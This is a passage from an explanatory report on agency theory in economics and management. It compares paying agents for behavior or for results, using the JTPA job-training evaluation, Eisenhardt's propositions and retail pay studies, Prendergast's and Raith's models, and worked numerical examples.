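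The same arithmetic applies if the salesperson finds a trick, such as having friends buy cameras this month and return them the next. Each unit of effort he puts into this adds 3 to measured sales and nothing to profit. If the owner leaves the bonus at 0.6, he puts 1.8 units into the trick, and measured sales rise from 6 to 11.4 while the value of the work stays at 3.6. The surplus falls from 1.8 to 0.18. If she knows about the trick and can't stop it, she should cut the bonus to about 0.32, which raises the surplus to about 0.95.

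An owner cannot learn the angle between *f* and *g* from the correlation between sales and profit in her accounts. Both probably rise in December and fall in a recession, so they could be closely correlated even if the salesperson's efforts affect them in quite different proportions. She needs to know whether the changes the salesperson causes in the measure come with changes in value.

### Job-training programs

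The Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA) set up a federal program that trained disadvantaged Americans for work through more than 600 local centers. It judged the centers partly on trainees' employment and earnings soon after they left. The program aimed to raise employment and earnings over the longer run, so these measures were early indicators. In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002) asked how well these indicators predicted what the training achieved. Their later paper, *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (2011), gives a fuller account of the analysis.

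Answering the question required an experiment, because the benefit of training is the difference between what a trainee earns and what the same person would have earned without it. At 16 centers, researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants to a group that could use the program or a control group that could not use it for 18 months. They surveyed people about 18 months after assignment, and a random subsample again at about 30 months. The researchers had tried to select centers at random, but too many refused, so they used volunteers. On average, the 16 centers looked much like the rest.

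Even an experiment can measure only the average effect of training on a group, not its effect on any one person. Heckman and colleagues therefore divided the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, recent work, welfare receipt and training center. They estimated how much the program raised each group's earnings and employment, correcting for the roughly 40 percent of people in the treatment group who never enrolled. Then they checked whether the groups that scored better on the official measures had also gained more.

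The table gives the results for earnings over 18 months. Each dollar figure is the difference in a group's gain associated with a higher score, and each percentage is the share of the variation in gains that the score explained.

| Official measure | Women: difference in gain | Women: share explained | Men: difference in gain | Men: share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage on leaving, $1 higher | −$578 | 8.1% | +$465 | 3.3% |
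| Employment on leaving, 10 points higher | −$12 | 0.04% | +$254 | 7.8% |
| Weekly earnings after 13 weeks, $1 higher | −$4 | 0.4% | +$7 | 2.0% |
| Employment after 13 weeks, 10 points higher | +$151 | 2.5% | +$258 | 2.6% |

Heckman and colleagues made the same comparison for earnings over 30 months and for employment over both periods. For women, 15 of the 16 relationships were negative. The strongest was a correlation of about −0.35, with groups of women who left on higher hourly wages tending to gain less in employment over 18 months. The employment measures did better for men. Three of the relationships were positive and significant at the 10 percent level, though a fourth was negative and significant at the same level.

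There is little evidence that higher scores on the measures went with smaller gains. Only one of the 32 relationships passes the usual 5 percent test, which is about what chance would produce. Noise is also part of the reason the measures explain so little of the variation in gains, because the gains of 43 small groups are themselves rough estimates. The evidence that the measures were of little use is much stronger, at least for women. Allowing for sampling error, a group whose employment rate on leaving was 10 points higher gained between $200 less and $180 more than other groups, while the gain for most women was around $800.

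The official measures recorded how trainees were doing, not how much the program had helped them. Women on welfare tended to have worse outcomes after the program than other women, but the program raised their earnings by about $3,600 over 30 months. For other women, the estimated effect was a loss of about $950, which was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A center that wanted good scores would have had reason to prefer the women who gained less. Measuring outcomes three months after trainees left didn't solve this, and these later measures usually explained even less of the gains than those taken when trainees left.

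Choosing applicants who are likely to score well is called cream skimming. The study found that it probably did little harm here, because scores were almost unrelated to gains, and choosing by likely score was therefore not much better or worse than choosing at random. The 2002 article also found evidence that centers changed their behavior in response to the standards.

Heckman and colleagues point out that their method could miss another kind of damage. In their invented example, a center serves two groups. Classroom training produces a gain of 100 but a score of only 20 for group A, and a gain of 30 and a score of 10 for group B. Help with job search produces a gain of 40 and a score of 40 for either group. A center maximizing gains would send A to classroom training and B to job search, for a total gain of 140. A center maximizing scores would send both to job search, for a total gain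 of 80. Researchers studying the second center would see two groups with identical scores and gains, and no sign of the loss. The method would also miss a benefit if the standards had made staff work harder for everyone.

They also reviewed six other studies of employment programs, of which four reached similar conclusions and two were more mixed. The most favorable study covered a program that trained women on welfare as home health aides. The trainees were similar and all received the same training, so differences in their later earnings may have better reflected the training's effect. Early indicators may therefore be more reliable where agents do similar work for similar people.

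### Signs that a measure is failing

The camera shop example suggests that the most useful check is a second measure, closer to what the principal values, which she applies to a small random sample of the work and doesn't pay anyone on. Nobody then has a reason to manipulate it, and it can be slow or expensive because she needs it only occasionally. If the paid measure rises and the unpaid one doesn't, as when sales went from 6 to 11.4 with no change in value, people have found a way to raise the paid measure that she doesn't want to pay for.

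She can also look at when and where good results appear. A rush of sales in the last days of each quarter, followed by a slump, suggests that salespeople are moving sales between periods. If many agents finish just above a quota and hardly any just below it, they are probably adjusting the work or the records. A change in the mix of customers or cases after the bonus begins suggests that agents are choosing the easy ones. Each of these patterns can have an innocent explanation (a quarter may end just before a holiday), so she should compare it with the pattern before the bonus began.

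If the ranking of agents changes almost completely from one year to the next, the problem is more likely to be assigning credit. The measure may be recording luck or the work of colleagues, and Heckman and colleagues note that rewards based on measures only weakly related to a program's goals often reward noise. If people often argue about whether a job is finished, the principal probably never stated the result clearly.

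Where precise and reliable measurement isn't possible, Ouchi expected a control system that relied on measurement to "systematically reward a narrow range of maladaptive behavior" and eventually lead to the organization's decline. He gave no data for this, and the job-training study found waste more than decline. But he was right that an imprecise measure can do more harm than adding error to people's pay, because people change their work to suit the measure.

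Discovering that an outcome measure has failed doesn't show a principal how the work should be done, so it isn't enough reason to pay for behavior instead. The owner of the camera shop may see that profits are flat while sales climb, and still not know that advice is worth three times as much as pressing. The job-training centers were in this position. Heckman and colleagues found few reliable differences between groups in how much they gained, and concluded that neither they nor, probably, the caseworkers really knew which applicants would benefit most. The government could have dropped its employment standards and issued rules about whom to train, but it would have had little basis for writing them.

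## Comparing the cost of the two contracts

Most principals can check an agent's behavior and measure his results to some extent, but both cost money. Agency theorists compare those costs to choose between the two contracts. Eisenhardt begins with a simple model in which the principal and the agent want different things, the result is easy to measure, and the agent dislikes risk more than the principal does. The assumption about risk is plausible because most people have one job, while a principal can spread her money over many investments.

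If the principal can see whether the agent did what she asked, she should pay for his behavior. If she tied his pay to results instead, she would have to pay him extra for bearing the risk and would gain nothing in return, because he was already doing what she wanted.

If the principal doesn't know what the agent has done, a flat wage gives him a chance to shirk. Eisenhardt's example is a research scientist who works on a private project on company time, in a field so complex that his managers can't tell. The principal can buy an information system that shows her what the agent does, and pay for behavior. Or she can pay for results, which gives him a reason to do what she wants even when she isn't watching, but she must pay him extra for bearing the risk.

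She should therefore compare the cost of measuring behavior with the cost of measuring results plus the extra pay for risk, and choose the cheaper contract.

Eisenhardt also treats a board of directors as an information system, because it can tell shareholders what a chief executive is doing. She expects shareholders with a well-informed board to tie less of the executive's pay to the company's performance. The board could then reward the executive for a sensible research project even if it failed. But it can do this only if its members can recognize a sensible project, and frequent meetings don't guarantee that.

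### The ten propositions

In 1989 Eisenhardt turned this argument into ten propositions. Propositions 1 and 2 are about what makes an agent act in the principal's interest. The other eight are about which contract a principal should prefer as some condition increases.

| | Condition | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The contract pays for outcomes | The agent is more likely to act in the principal's interest | The same actions reward both of them |
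| 2 | The principal can verify behavior | The agent is more likely to act in the principal's interest | He knows he can't deceive her |
| 3 | More information systems | Favors behavior-based contracts | They show her what the agent did |
| 4 | More outcome uncertainty | Favors behavior-based contracts | Passing risk to the agent costs more |
| 5 | An agent who dislikes risk more | Favors behavior-based contracts | He wants more pay for bearing risk |
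| 6 | A principal who dislikes risk more | Favors outcome-based contracts | She gains more by passing risk on |
| 7 | More conflict between their goals | Favors outcome-based contracts | He needs a stronger reason to do what she wants |
| 8 | A more programmable task | Favors behavior-based contracts | His behavior is easier to observe and evaluate |
| 9 | A more measurable outcome | Favors outcome-based contracts | Paying for results becomes easier |
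| 10 | A longer relationship | Favors behavior-based contracts | She learns about him and can judge his behavior better |

Each proposition describes the effect of one factor with everything else held constant, so two propositions can favor different contracts in the same firm. A small new company usually has very uncertain results, which favors behavior-based contracts under proposition 4. But its managers may be afraid of bankruptcy, which favors outcome-based contracts under proposition 6. Eisenhardt expects the fear of bankruptcy to matter more, so that such a company buys its components from a supplier, who then carries some of the risk, while a larger firm would make them itself. Checking this for a particular company would require knowing how much each risk costs.

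Proposition 3 is also not clear-cut, because a better accounting system could make either contract cheaper. Budgets and accounting systems record results as well as behavior, and in her 1985 paper Eisenhardt says that firms can use information systems to make up for outcomes that are hard to measure.

Corgnet and Hernán-González, in *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, tested the reasoning behind Eisenhardt's proposition 4 in a simulated workplace in a laboratory. When the link between effort and output was noisier, principals raised fixed pay and cut performance pay, as the theory predicts. The agents then produced substantially more than in the less noisy condition, despite their weaker incentives. The theory may therefore correctly predict how principals respond to risk without fully explaining what makes agents work.

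### Four ways to design the job

The principal can also change the conditions. Eisenhardt's 1985 paper begins with several management problems, including one about a fast food chain that has bought out its franchisees. The chain must now decide how to evaluate and reward store managers who are spread over a wide area and whose work demands long hours and attention to detail. The paper ends with four design options, which the chain could apply as follows.

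The chain could simplify the job with a fixed menu, timers on the fryers and a posted cleaning schedule. An inspector who visits occasionally could then see whether a manager is doing what the chain pays him to do.

The firm could leave the manager with a more complex and interesting job and buy information about how the manager does it, for example by hiring area supervisors and requiring weekly reports. Eisenhardt thinks a firm that bought enough information could evaluate behavior even in the jobs that are hardest to observe, but she warns that, taken to the extreme, this leads to a huge number of measures.

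The company could leave the job complex and pay the manager a share of the restaurant's profit. This makes evaluation much simpler and lets the manager adapt to local customers, but he bears more risk. He may also resent being held responsible for things he doesn't control. Eisenhardt points out that salespeople on commission usually don't choose the store's merchandise, prices or advertising, and she lists dissatisfaction and turnover as probable consequences.

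Finally, it could rely on what Ouchi calls a clan, perhaps by promoting only people who have worked in its kitchens for years. Eisenhardt finds this option attractive when any kind of measurement is expensive, as in research or professional services, but considers it slow to put in place.

The chain pays for behavior whether it simplifies the job or buys information, so it still needs to know how a good restaurant runs.

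### When the principal may prescribe the wrong method

Another of Eisenhardt's opening problems is about a metals company whose sales force is used to selling to small and medium-sized firms. Market analyses indicate that the company should concentrate on larger, more profitable customers, but many of the salesmen disagree. Agency theorists would usually treat this as a conflict of preferences. The salesmen may well prefer their old customers, but they also visit those customers every week and may know something the analysts don't. If the salesmen are right, the company will lose money by paying them to call on large firms, even if it checks carefully that they make the calls.

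Prendergast (2002) built a theory around this possibility in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* to explain why firms often tie pay more closely to results where results are less certain. This pattern is the opposite of proposition 4. Sharecroppers, for example, tend to keep a larger share of the crop where returns vary more.

Prendergast illustrates his explanation with an unnamed construction company that employs project managers in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most decisions and pays the manager a salary with a small bonus. It knows little about Armenia, so it leaves most decisions there to the manager and ties his pay to the project's profit. Measuring the manager's performance is harder in Armenia, so a theory based on risk alone would predict a weaker link between pay and profit there than in Canada.

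In his model, an agent works on one of several activities. Output is *v* + *e*, where *e* is the agent's effort and *v* is the value of the activity he chooses. The agent knows the true value of every activity, but the principal knows only each activity's average value and the standard deviation, *σ*. She can check his effort at a cost *m*ₑ or measure his output at a higher cost *m*ᵧ. Both are risk-neutral, so the result does not depend on extra pay for bearing risk.

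If the agent didn't care which activity he worked on, the principal would have no reason to measure output. She could pay for effort and let him choose, and he would be willing to pick the most valuable activity. Prendergast therefore assumes that the agent gets a small private benefit, *B*, from one of the activities, and that the principal doesn't know which one. The agent works on that activity if she pays for effort and lets him choose, but on the most valuable one if she pays for output.

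Suppose that two activities look equally good to the principal, with values that follow a normal distribution around zero. If the agent picks the better one every time, its value will average *σ*/√π, or about 0.56*σ*. Paying for output is then better when

*σ*/√π > *m*ᵧ − *m*ₑ + *B*/2.

The last term is there because an agent paid for effort always gets to work on his favorite activity, while an agent paid for output does so only half the time. If *B* is close to zero and measuring output costs 3 more than checking effort, the principal should pay for output once *σ* exceeds about 5.3. With three activities to choose from, the best one averages about 0.85*σ*, and the threshold falls to about 3.5.

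Prendergast concludes that complex jobs, in which a person could usefully do many different things, are more likely to need outcome-based pay. Economists who study agents with several tasks usually expect the opposite, because a complex job has more aspects that nobody measures. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on how good the available measure of output is.

The principal can also limit the agent's choice of activity without dictating it. When uncertainty is moderate, she may do best to rule out the least promising activity, let the agent choose among the others and still pay for effort. Similarly, a chain might forbid its store managers to sell certain goods but otherwise let them decide what to stock.

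Eisenhardt's outcome uncertainty comes from events such as a recession, whereas Prendergast's is uncertainty about the best action, which the agent can resolve but the principal can't. A project in Armenia probably involves a lot of both. Prendergast accepts that the cost of risk still matters, and claims only that the effect of uncertainty about the best action may be large enough to outweigh it.

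Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, models an agent who knows more than the principal about how his actions will benefit her. Paying for inputs, such as hours or procedures, keeps the agent's income as steady as possible, but output pay is needed to encourage him to use his knowledge efficiently. Raith finds that paying for both is generally best.

### A worked example

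The following example is invented for this report. The owner of a chain opens a shop in a new town and hires a local manager for a year. The manager can run it with low prices and self-service, or with higher prices and expert advice. The method that suits the town yields $100,000 and the other yields $40,000. The manager knows which method suits the town, but the owner has to guess and is right with probability *p*.

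Under the behavior contract, the owner pays $5,000 to check that the manager runs the shop the way she tells him to. Under the outcome contract, she pays $8,000 to measure the shop's results properly and another $9,000 to the manager, who wants it for the risk of having his pay depend on them. His ordinary wage is the same under both contracts, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars.

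If the owner were sure of the method, she would only need to compare costs, as Eisenhardt does. Checking behavior costs 5. Paying for results costs 17, with 8 for measuring them and 9 for compensating the manager for risk, so she should pay for behavior. She should do so even if the manager doesn't mind risk, because 5 is still less than 8.

If she isn't sure, a behavior-based contract is worth

100*p* + 40(1 − *p*) − 5 = 35 + 60*p*.

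Under an outcome-based contract, the manager picks the right method himself, so the contract is worth 100 − 8 − 9 = 83. The behavior-based contract is better when 35 + 60*p* > 83, or when *p* is greater than 0.8. If the manager needs no compensation for risk, the outcome-based contract is worth 92, and the owner should pay for behavior only when *p* is greater than 0.95.

| Chance that the owner names the right method | Behavior-based contract | Outcome-based contract | Outcome-based contract, no pay for risk |
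|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 65 | 83 | 92 |
| 0.80 | 83 | 83 | 92 |
| 0.90 | 89 | 83 | 92 |
| 0.95 | 92 | 83 | 92 |
| 1.00 | 95 | 83 | 92 |

The same condition can be written as

(1 − *p*) × 60 < 8 + 9 − 5.

The left side is the loss the owner should expect from sometimes prescribing the wrong method, and the right side is how much more the outcome-based contract costs. She can accept up to a 20 percent chance of prescribing the wrong method, because the outcome-based contract costs 12 more and a mistake costs 60.

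The loss from a mistake matters as much as its probability. If the wrong method yielded 88 instead of 40, a mistake would cost only 12, and the owner should pay for behavior even if she is very likely to be wrong. If the wrong method lost 140, a mistake would cost 240, and she would need to be more than 95 percent sure that she knew the right method before paying for behavior. A large potential loss is a reason to pay for the result here, because the manager knows the right method and the owner may not. In Ouchi's Apollo example, it was a reason to watch every step, because the ground controllers knew the right steps.

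The example also shows how both Eisenhardt and Prendergast can be right about uncertainty. Suppose the owner opens a second shop in a foreign city. Results there vary more, so the manager wants 15 for the risk instead of 9. This alone would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 and make a behavior-based contract more attractive, in line with proposition 4. But the owner also knows less about the city. If her chance of naming the right method is 0.9 at home and 0.6 abroad, the behavior-based contract is worth 89 at home and 71 abroad, while the outcome-based contract is worth 83 at home and 77 abroad. She should pay for behavior at home and for results abroad, although results abroad are riskier.

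A mixed contract can do better than either. The outcome-based contract gives the manager a reason both to work and to pick the right method. Suppose instead that the owner spends 5 to check that the manager is working and pays him a wage for doing so. Suppose also that the manager only slightly prefers the wrong method, so a bonus of 10 percent of the results is enough to change his mind. In the standard model, the compensation for risk grows with the square of the agent's share. If a manager who bears all the variation in results wants 9 for the risk, one who bears a tenth of it wants only 0.09. The mixed contract is then worth 100 − 5 − 8 − 0.09, or about 86.9. This is better than the pure outcome-based contract, and better than prescribing a method unless *p* is greater than about 0.87. It is a simple version of Raith's conclusion that principals should usually pay for both behavior and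 outcomes. If the manager strongly preferred the wrong method, the bonus would have to be larger, and much of the saving would disappear.

### A distorted measure of results

So far the measure of results has rewarded the right method, but, as in the camera shop, it may not. Low prices might raise this year's sales while driving away customers who would have come back for advice. If so, a manager paid on this year's sales will cut prices even if he knows it is a mistake.

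Let *d* be the chance that the wrong method scores better on the owner's measure. The outcome-based contract is now worth 83 − 60*d*, and the behavior-based contract is better when

*p* > 0.8 − *d*.

Each percentage point of distortion therefore lowers the threshold by one percentage point. If the measure favors the wrong method 30 percent of the time, the owner does equally well by choosing a method with a coin toss and enforcing it. If it does so 80 percent of the time, the outcome-based contract is never better. The manager may also waste effort on the measure without changing his method, for instance by spending evenings improving the accounts. If this reduces value by 6, the threshold falls by 10 percentage points.

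Distortion may be worse where the owner knows least. Prendergast considers a surgeon whose pay depends on how many of his patients die, which gives him a reason to avoid risky cases. Colleagues would probably notice if he refused difficult appendectomies, because they know what to expect from a routine operation, but they would find it much harder to tell with experimental surgery. Accounts may likewise be easier to manipulate in Armenia than in Canada. Prendergast finds that his own result can reverse if distortion grows fast enough with uncertainty, so that principals should pay for behavior in uncertain conditions. In the foreign shop example, the outcome-based contract was ahead by 6. It would lose this lead if its measure favored the wrong method just 10 percent of the time.

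### What the example assumes

The most important assumption is that the manager knows the right method. Suppose he picks it with probability *a* when his pay depends on results. Leaving out distortion, the outcome-based contract is worth 40 + 60*a* − 17, and the owner should prefer the behavior-based contract whenever *p* > *a* − 0.2. The choice therefore depends on how much more the manager knows than the owner does. If each has a 50 percent chance of being right, the behavior-based contract is worth 65 and the outcome-based contract 53. Not knowing how to run the shop is not enough reason for an owner to switch to paying for results, because the manager may not know either. Outcome-based pay might give him a reason to find out, but experiments would have to test whether agents do so.

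The example also assumes that a manager who is paid a plain wage and free to choose his method would not choose the right one. If he would, the owner could pay the wage, check only that he is working, and get 95, more than she gets from the outcome-based contract or the mix. Prendergast excludes this case by giving the agent a favorite activity. An owner who has chosen her manager well may be closer to this case than she realizes.

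She has reason to doubt the manager's word on which method is right if he might prefer one of them. Prendergast considers a version with three activities, in which the agent can usefully tell the principal which activity suits neither of them. This makes paying for effort more attractive, but paying for output is still better when uncertainty is high enough.

It also matters whether the manager follows the owner's method and whether she can tell if he has. A manager who is sure she is wrong may follow it halfheartedly, so that the shop earns less than 40. Or he may secretly use his own, so that the shop earns 100 and she wrongly credits her method.

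Finally, the example covers only one year. If luck doesn't obscure the results, an owner who measures them in the first year will learn whether she prescribed the right method. Suppose she has only a 50 percent chance of being right. She prescribes a method, spends 8 to measure the results, and ends the year with 57, compared with 83 under the outcome-based contract. In every later year she can enforce the right method and get 95. By the end of the fourth year she is ahead, with 342 against 332. Prescribing a method in order to learn is therefore a good plan if the same method will keep working. If the best way to run the shop changes every year, she has to keep guessing, whereas under an outcome-based contract the manager can adapt without any change to the contract.

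## How well the theory predicts what employers choose

Eisenhardt's theory predicts when an owner will pay a wage and when a commission. Researchers have mostly tested it by checking what employers do. Eisenhardt ran such a test in her 1985 paper, using shops in a suburban shopping center in the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Fifty-four shops

Eisenhardt approached all 95 specialty stores (those with less than 8,000 square feet of selling space) in the shopping center and got usable answers from 54. The average shop had about 2,000 square feet and eight employees. The shops sold clothes, cameras, toys, shoes, cheese and sporting goods, and ranged from a single local store to a branch of a 948-store chain. Every manager filled in a questionnaire, and in 43 shops one or two salespeople also answered questions.

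Retail suited Eisenhardt's study because it resembles a competitive market, so a theory about which contract is efficient ought to describe what shops do. Retail salespeople also change jobs often, seldom win promotion and aren't rigorously selected, so she could ignore clan control and concentrate on pay. In 33 shops the salespeople earned a salary or an hourly wage. In the other 21 they earned commission, usually on top of a salary, and the commission was always at least 30 percent of their pay.

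Eisenhardt had four hypotheses about when a shop would be more likely to pay a salary. The table lists her measures and the F value for each. An F value compares the variation in pay that a factor explains with the variation left unexplained, so a higher value means a clearer relationship.

| A salary is more likely when | Measures | F value | Significant at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The selling job is more programmable | Less service, less effort by customers in choosing, less time with each buyer, shorter training | 27.8 | 1% |
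| Managers can watch salespeople more easily | Less floor space, fewer employees, fewer salespeople per supervisor | 6.1 | 5% |
| Commissions are more expensive to administer | Fewer stores in the chain, private or family ownership | 4.7 | 5% |
| Sales are more uncertain | More local competitors selling the same kind of goods, higher failure rates for that kind of shop in 1975 and 1979 | 3.6 | 10% |

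All four relationships were in the direction Eisenhardt predicted, and together the factors explained 49 percent of the variation in the type of pay (an R² of 0.49). On the usual interpretation of these tests, programmability explained about 36 percent of the variation that the other three factors left unexplained, and the same figure for uncertainty was about 7 percent. An earlier study of retail clerks had found that men and people selling expensive goods earned more, so she also tested whether the share of men on the staff or the size of a typical purchase predicted the type of pay. Neither did, and adding them left the R² at 0.49.

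She then used the four factors to guess each shop's pay plan and was right about 45 of the 54, or 83 percent. She gives two baselines for how well someone could guess without the theory. Her text swaps them, but her classification table has them the right way round. Guessing that every shop pays a salary is right for 33 shops, or 61 percent. Sorting the shops at random in proportion to the size of the two groups is right 57 percent of the time in her table, although the average over many random sortings would be nearer 52 percent.

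The four factors reduced the number of wrong guesses from 21 to 9, a good result for a theory with so few variables. But Eisenhardt fitted the rule to the same 54 shops she used to test it, so it would probably do somewhat worse in another shopping center.

### What the programmability measure captured

Programmability was by far the best predictor, but it is unclear what Eisenhardt's measure of it captured. Eisenhardt used the amount of service because service is abstract, varies from one customer to the next and is difficult to monitor. A manager will therefore probably have trouble checking how someone sells cameras, but may still know how to sell them.

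Longer training may even indicate a more programmable job. Eisenhardt reasoned that a less programmable job takes longer to learn because it requires more product knowledge and selling technique. But a shop can spend six months teaching people to sell only if it has six months of material to teach. Airline pilots, for example, train for years and then work from checklists. In Ouchi's terms, long training could mean that the employer understands the process well.

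Suppose a running-shoe shop has a tested routine for watching customers run and choosing a shoe for them, which takes 25 minutes to carry out and a month to learn. A gallery next door spends as much time with each buyer and on training its staff, but nobody there can explain why some people buy paintings and others leave. The two shops would get similar scores for programmability, but only the shoe shop's owner has a routine she could pay her staff to follow, if she found a way to check that they did.

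The measure may also have captured how much a salesperson affects sales. When customers take goods off the shelf and pay at a counter, the clerk has little influence on what they buy, so a commission would mostly reward him for working on a busy day. A salesperson who spends half an hour with each customer has far more. An owner might therefore pay commission in high-service shops because extra effort there brings in more money, whether or not she can specify or observe the right behavior.

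The pay plan could also have shaped the job. Salespeople on commission have a reason to stay with a customer who looks likely to buy, which would raise the level of service and the time spent with each buyer. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish this from the effect she had in mind.

These problems don't affect her finding that shops with more service are more likely to pay commission, but they make the study weak evidence that employers pay for behavior when they know the right method. Kirsch's survey of software projects came closer to testing that, because it measured how much the sponsor knew about developing systems.

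In a 1975 study of employees at five levels of a hierarchy, Ouchi and Maguire found that managers controlled behavior when they understood how means led to ends and could therefore give proper instructions. Ouchi's table, published four years later, would predict this. But managers measured output because they needed legitimate evidence of performance. Ouchi and Maguire concluded that the two kinds of control are independent and do not substitute for each other.

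Eisenhardt thought her shops contradicted this conclusion. Small chains, for which commissions are expensive to run, tended to have shops where managers could easily watch their staff, and she inferred that they used supervision instead of commission. But she measured the cost of commissions partly by the size of the chain, and ease of supervision by the size of the shop and its staff, so the correlation may show only that small chains tend to run small shops.

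The two studies also measured different things. Ouchi and Maguire studied how managers judge their salespeople, and a manager can do this both by watching them and by reading their sales figures. Eisenhardt put each shop's pay into one of two categories, so her measure could not show a shop using both. If a salesperson earned 70 percent of his pay as salary and 30 percent as commission, his pay counted as outcome-based, even if his manager watched him all day.

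Ouchi later studied control in 78 department store companies and found that larger companies relied more on output measures. The effect of size depended on how many levels and departments a company had and on how similar the work was within a department. A company's structure and the kind of customers it served together accounted for about a third of the variation in control. Eisenhardt likewise found that larger chains were more likely to pay commission.

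But they suggest different reasons for it. Eisenhardt's is that a large chain can run a commission system cheaply. Ouchi's research suggests that senior managers in a large company are too far from the shop floor to judge anyone's work themselves, so the people below them have to supply figures. If so, a company may adopt an outcome measure because it convinces superiors, even if it isn't a good guide to the value of the work.

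### Tradition

In 1988 Eisenhardt published another analysis of 54 specialty shops, adding predictions from institutional theory. Institutional theorists argue that organizations often adopt a practice because it is customary and keep it because they have always had it. The type of merchandise and the age of the chain predicted whether a shop paid salary or commission. Eisenhardt reported in her 1989 review that programmability, supervision and uncertainty also predicted it, and she recommended using the two theories together. If these were the same 54 shops as in the earlier analysis, the 1988 paper adds a second explanation but does not independently test the first.

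On the institutional explanation, shoe shops might pay commission because shoe shops have always done so, and a new shop might copy them without comparing costs. The age of a chain could matter because a company tends to keep the pay plan that was common when it started. Following custom can be sensible, since a trade's custom may reflect what many owners learned by trial and error, and copying it then gives the right answer with little effort. But a custom can also persist after the conditions that made it sensible have changed.

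The importance of merchandise also complicates the 1985 result for uncertainty. Eisenhardt took the number of competitors and the failure rates from records for each category of goods, so every shop in a category got the same score. Women's clothing was the most uncertain category. If women's clothing shops traditionally paid salaries for some other reason, that would look exactly like an effect of uncertainty.

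She used these records because the managers she interviewed could describe the uncertainty of their own sales only vaguely. A manager with no clear idea of how uncertain her results are is unlikely to have set pay by comparing the cost of risk with the cost of supervision. Uncertainty could still affect pay indirectly, for example if salespeople refuse to work on commission where sales are erratic, or if someone at headquarters has better figures.

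### Results that are hard to measure

Nearly all the shops in Eisenhardt's study could count their sales, so it provides little evidence about employers who have trouble measuring results. Anderson (1985), in *The Salesperson as Outside Agent or Employee*, studied 13 makers of electronic components in 159 American sales districts. In each district the company could use its own salespeople or independent representatives, who sell for several manufacturers and are paid on commission. The harder it was to evaluate a salesperson's performance, the more likely the company was to use its own staff and supervise them. Companies also tended to use their own staff where the job involved a lot of work besides selling.

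Anderson's study supports the theory in a setting quite different from a shopping center. Eisenhardt notes that the difficulty of measuring outcomes was the strongest predictor in the study, and that Anderson measured this difficulty by the amount of nonselling work and the number of sales made jointly by a team. In these situations, a commission would pay people for only part of the job or pay the wrong person.

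Two of Anderson's other results fit less well with Eisenhardt's. The first is that companies with complex product lines that were hard to learn tended to use employed salespeople. In the shops Eisenhardt studied, jobs that took longer to learn counted as less programmable, and those jobs tended to be paid by commission. Transaction cost theory, which Anderson worked from, offers a reason for the difference. A company that has spent months teaching someone about its own products can't easily transfer that investment to anyone else, so it may want to keep that person on staff. The second result is that company size made no difference in Anderson's data.

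Anderson also found no relationship between the use of commissioned representatives and the amount of travel a district required. This is a little surprising, because managers can't easily watch someone who is on the road, so the theory predicts more use of representatives in districts that require more travel. But hiring an outside firm involves more than choosing a pay plan. Representatives may also offer contacts or spread the cost of a trip over several manufacturers' products.

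Tremblay, Côté and Balkin (1998), in *Explaining Sales Pay Strategy Using Agency, Transaction Cost and Resource Dependence Theories*, surveyed 325 French-Canadian organizations. They measured the share of a salesperson's direct pay that came as salary, so they did not have to sort mixed plans into two categories. Salary made up a larger share where the task was more programmable and where managers could more easily observe behavior, as Eisenhardt had found in the shops.

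Tremblay and colleagues also predicted that salary would make up a larger share of pay where sales results were harder to measure, but they found the opposite. This contradicts Eisenhardt's ninth proposition, as well as Anderson's main result and a 1989 survey by John and Weitz, which the team had cited in support of its prediction.

The result has several possible explanations. Employers who pay commission may notice the faults in their sales figures because salespeople argue about them, while employers who pay a salary never test their figures hard enough to find out. In that case, employers would report difficulty in measuring results because they pay commission, rather than choose commission because of that difficulty. Or the companies may have had other problems that a salary would not have solved, such as staff who sell far from the office. The result could also come from the questions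 the survey asked. It would take another study with better measures to decide between these explanations.

The survey gives some support to the idea that commission depends on how much a salesperson can affect sales. Tremblay and colleagues found that salary made up a smaller share of pay where salespeople's performance varied widely. Where it does, an employer gains a lot by attracting strong salespeople and getting more work out of them, however much she knows about how they work. This makes it harder to attribute the link between service and commission in the shops to programmability alone.

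They also expected companies that paid more of their salespeople's expenses to pay less salary, because an expense account already takes some of the risk off the salesperson. Instead, those companies paid more salary. Some employers may prefer to carry most of the risk themselves in every part of the pay package.

### Uncertain results

Uncertainty was the weakest predictor in the shops, and the evidence on it elsewhere is mixed. Tremblay and colleagues found that neither market uncertainty nor uncertainty about making a sale predicted salary's share of pay. In the earlier work they review, John and Weitz found that companies with unstable or unpredictable sales relied more on salary, consistent with Eisenhardt's fourth proposition. But a 1996 study of middle managers by Stroh and colleagues linked uncertainty with more variable pay, and Balkin and Gomez-Mejia found that early-stage firms,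 which face more uncertainty, used more incentive pay than mature ones.

The journal version (Tremblay, Côté and Balkin, 2003) gives uncertainty a bigger role than the 1998 paper does. Measures of uncertainty together added 8 percentage points to the variation the model explained, compared with 9 points for measures of how well the employer could judge performance and 5 for measures of the salespeople's control over resources the company needed. The two versions may be consistent, because the 1998 paper discusses expense accounts and the power to negotiate prices under uncertainty, and both predicted pay. Most of the 8 points could come from them.

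Prendergast's argument could explain why researchers keep getting different answers. The risk of a recession favors salary, while an employer's ignorance of the best method favors commission. Surveys of how hard sales are to predict will mix the two, and their effects could easily cancel out. Failure rates, which Eisenhardt used, have the same problem, since shops fail both when there is a recession and when nobody has worked out how to sell the product.

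The theory can also fit almost any result about uncertainty if researchers don't measure attitudes to risk. Walker and Weber found in 1984 that uncertainty about technology and demand had no effect on whether a large car manufacturer made its components or bought them. Eisenhardt argued that agency theory could explain this if the managers were indifferent to risk, which she thought reasonable because no single component matters much to such a large firm. She may be right, but if uncertainty had mattered, researchers could have used the same theory to explain that by assuming that the managers disliked risk. She recommended that researchers measure attitudes to risk, for instance by offering people lotteries.

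### Bargaining in the laboratory

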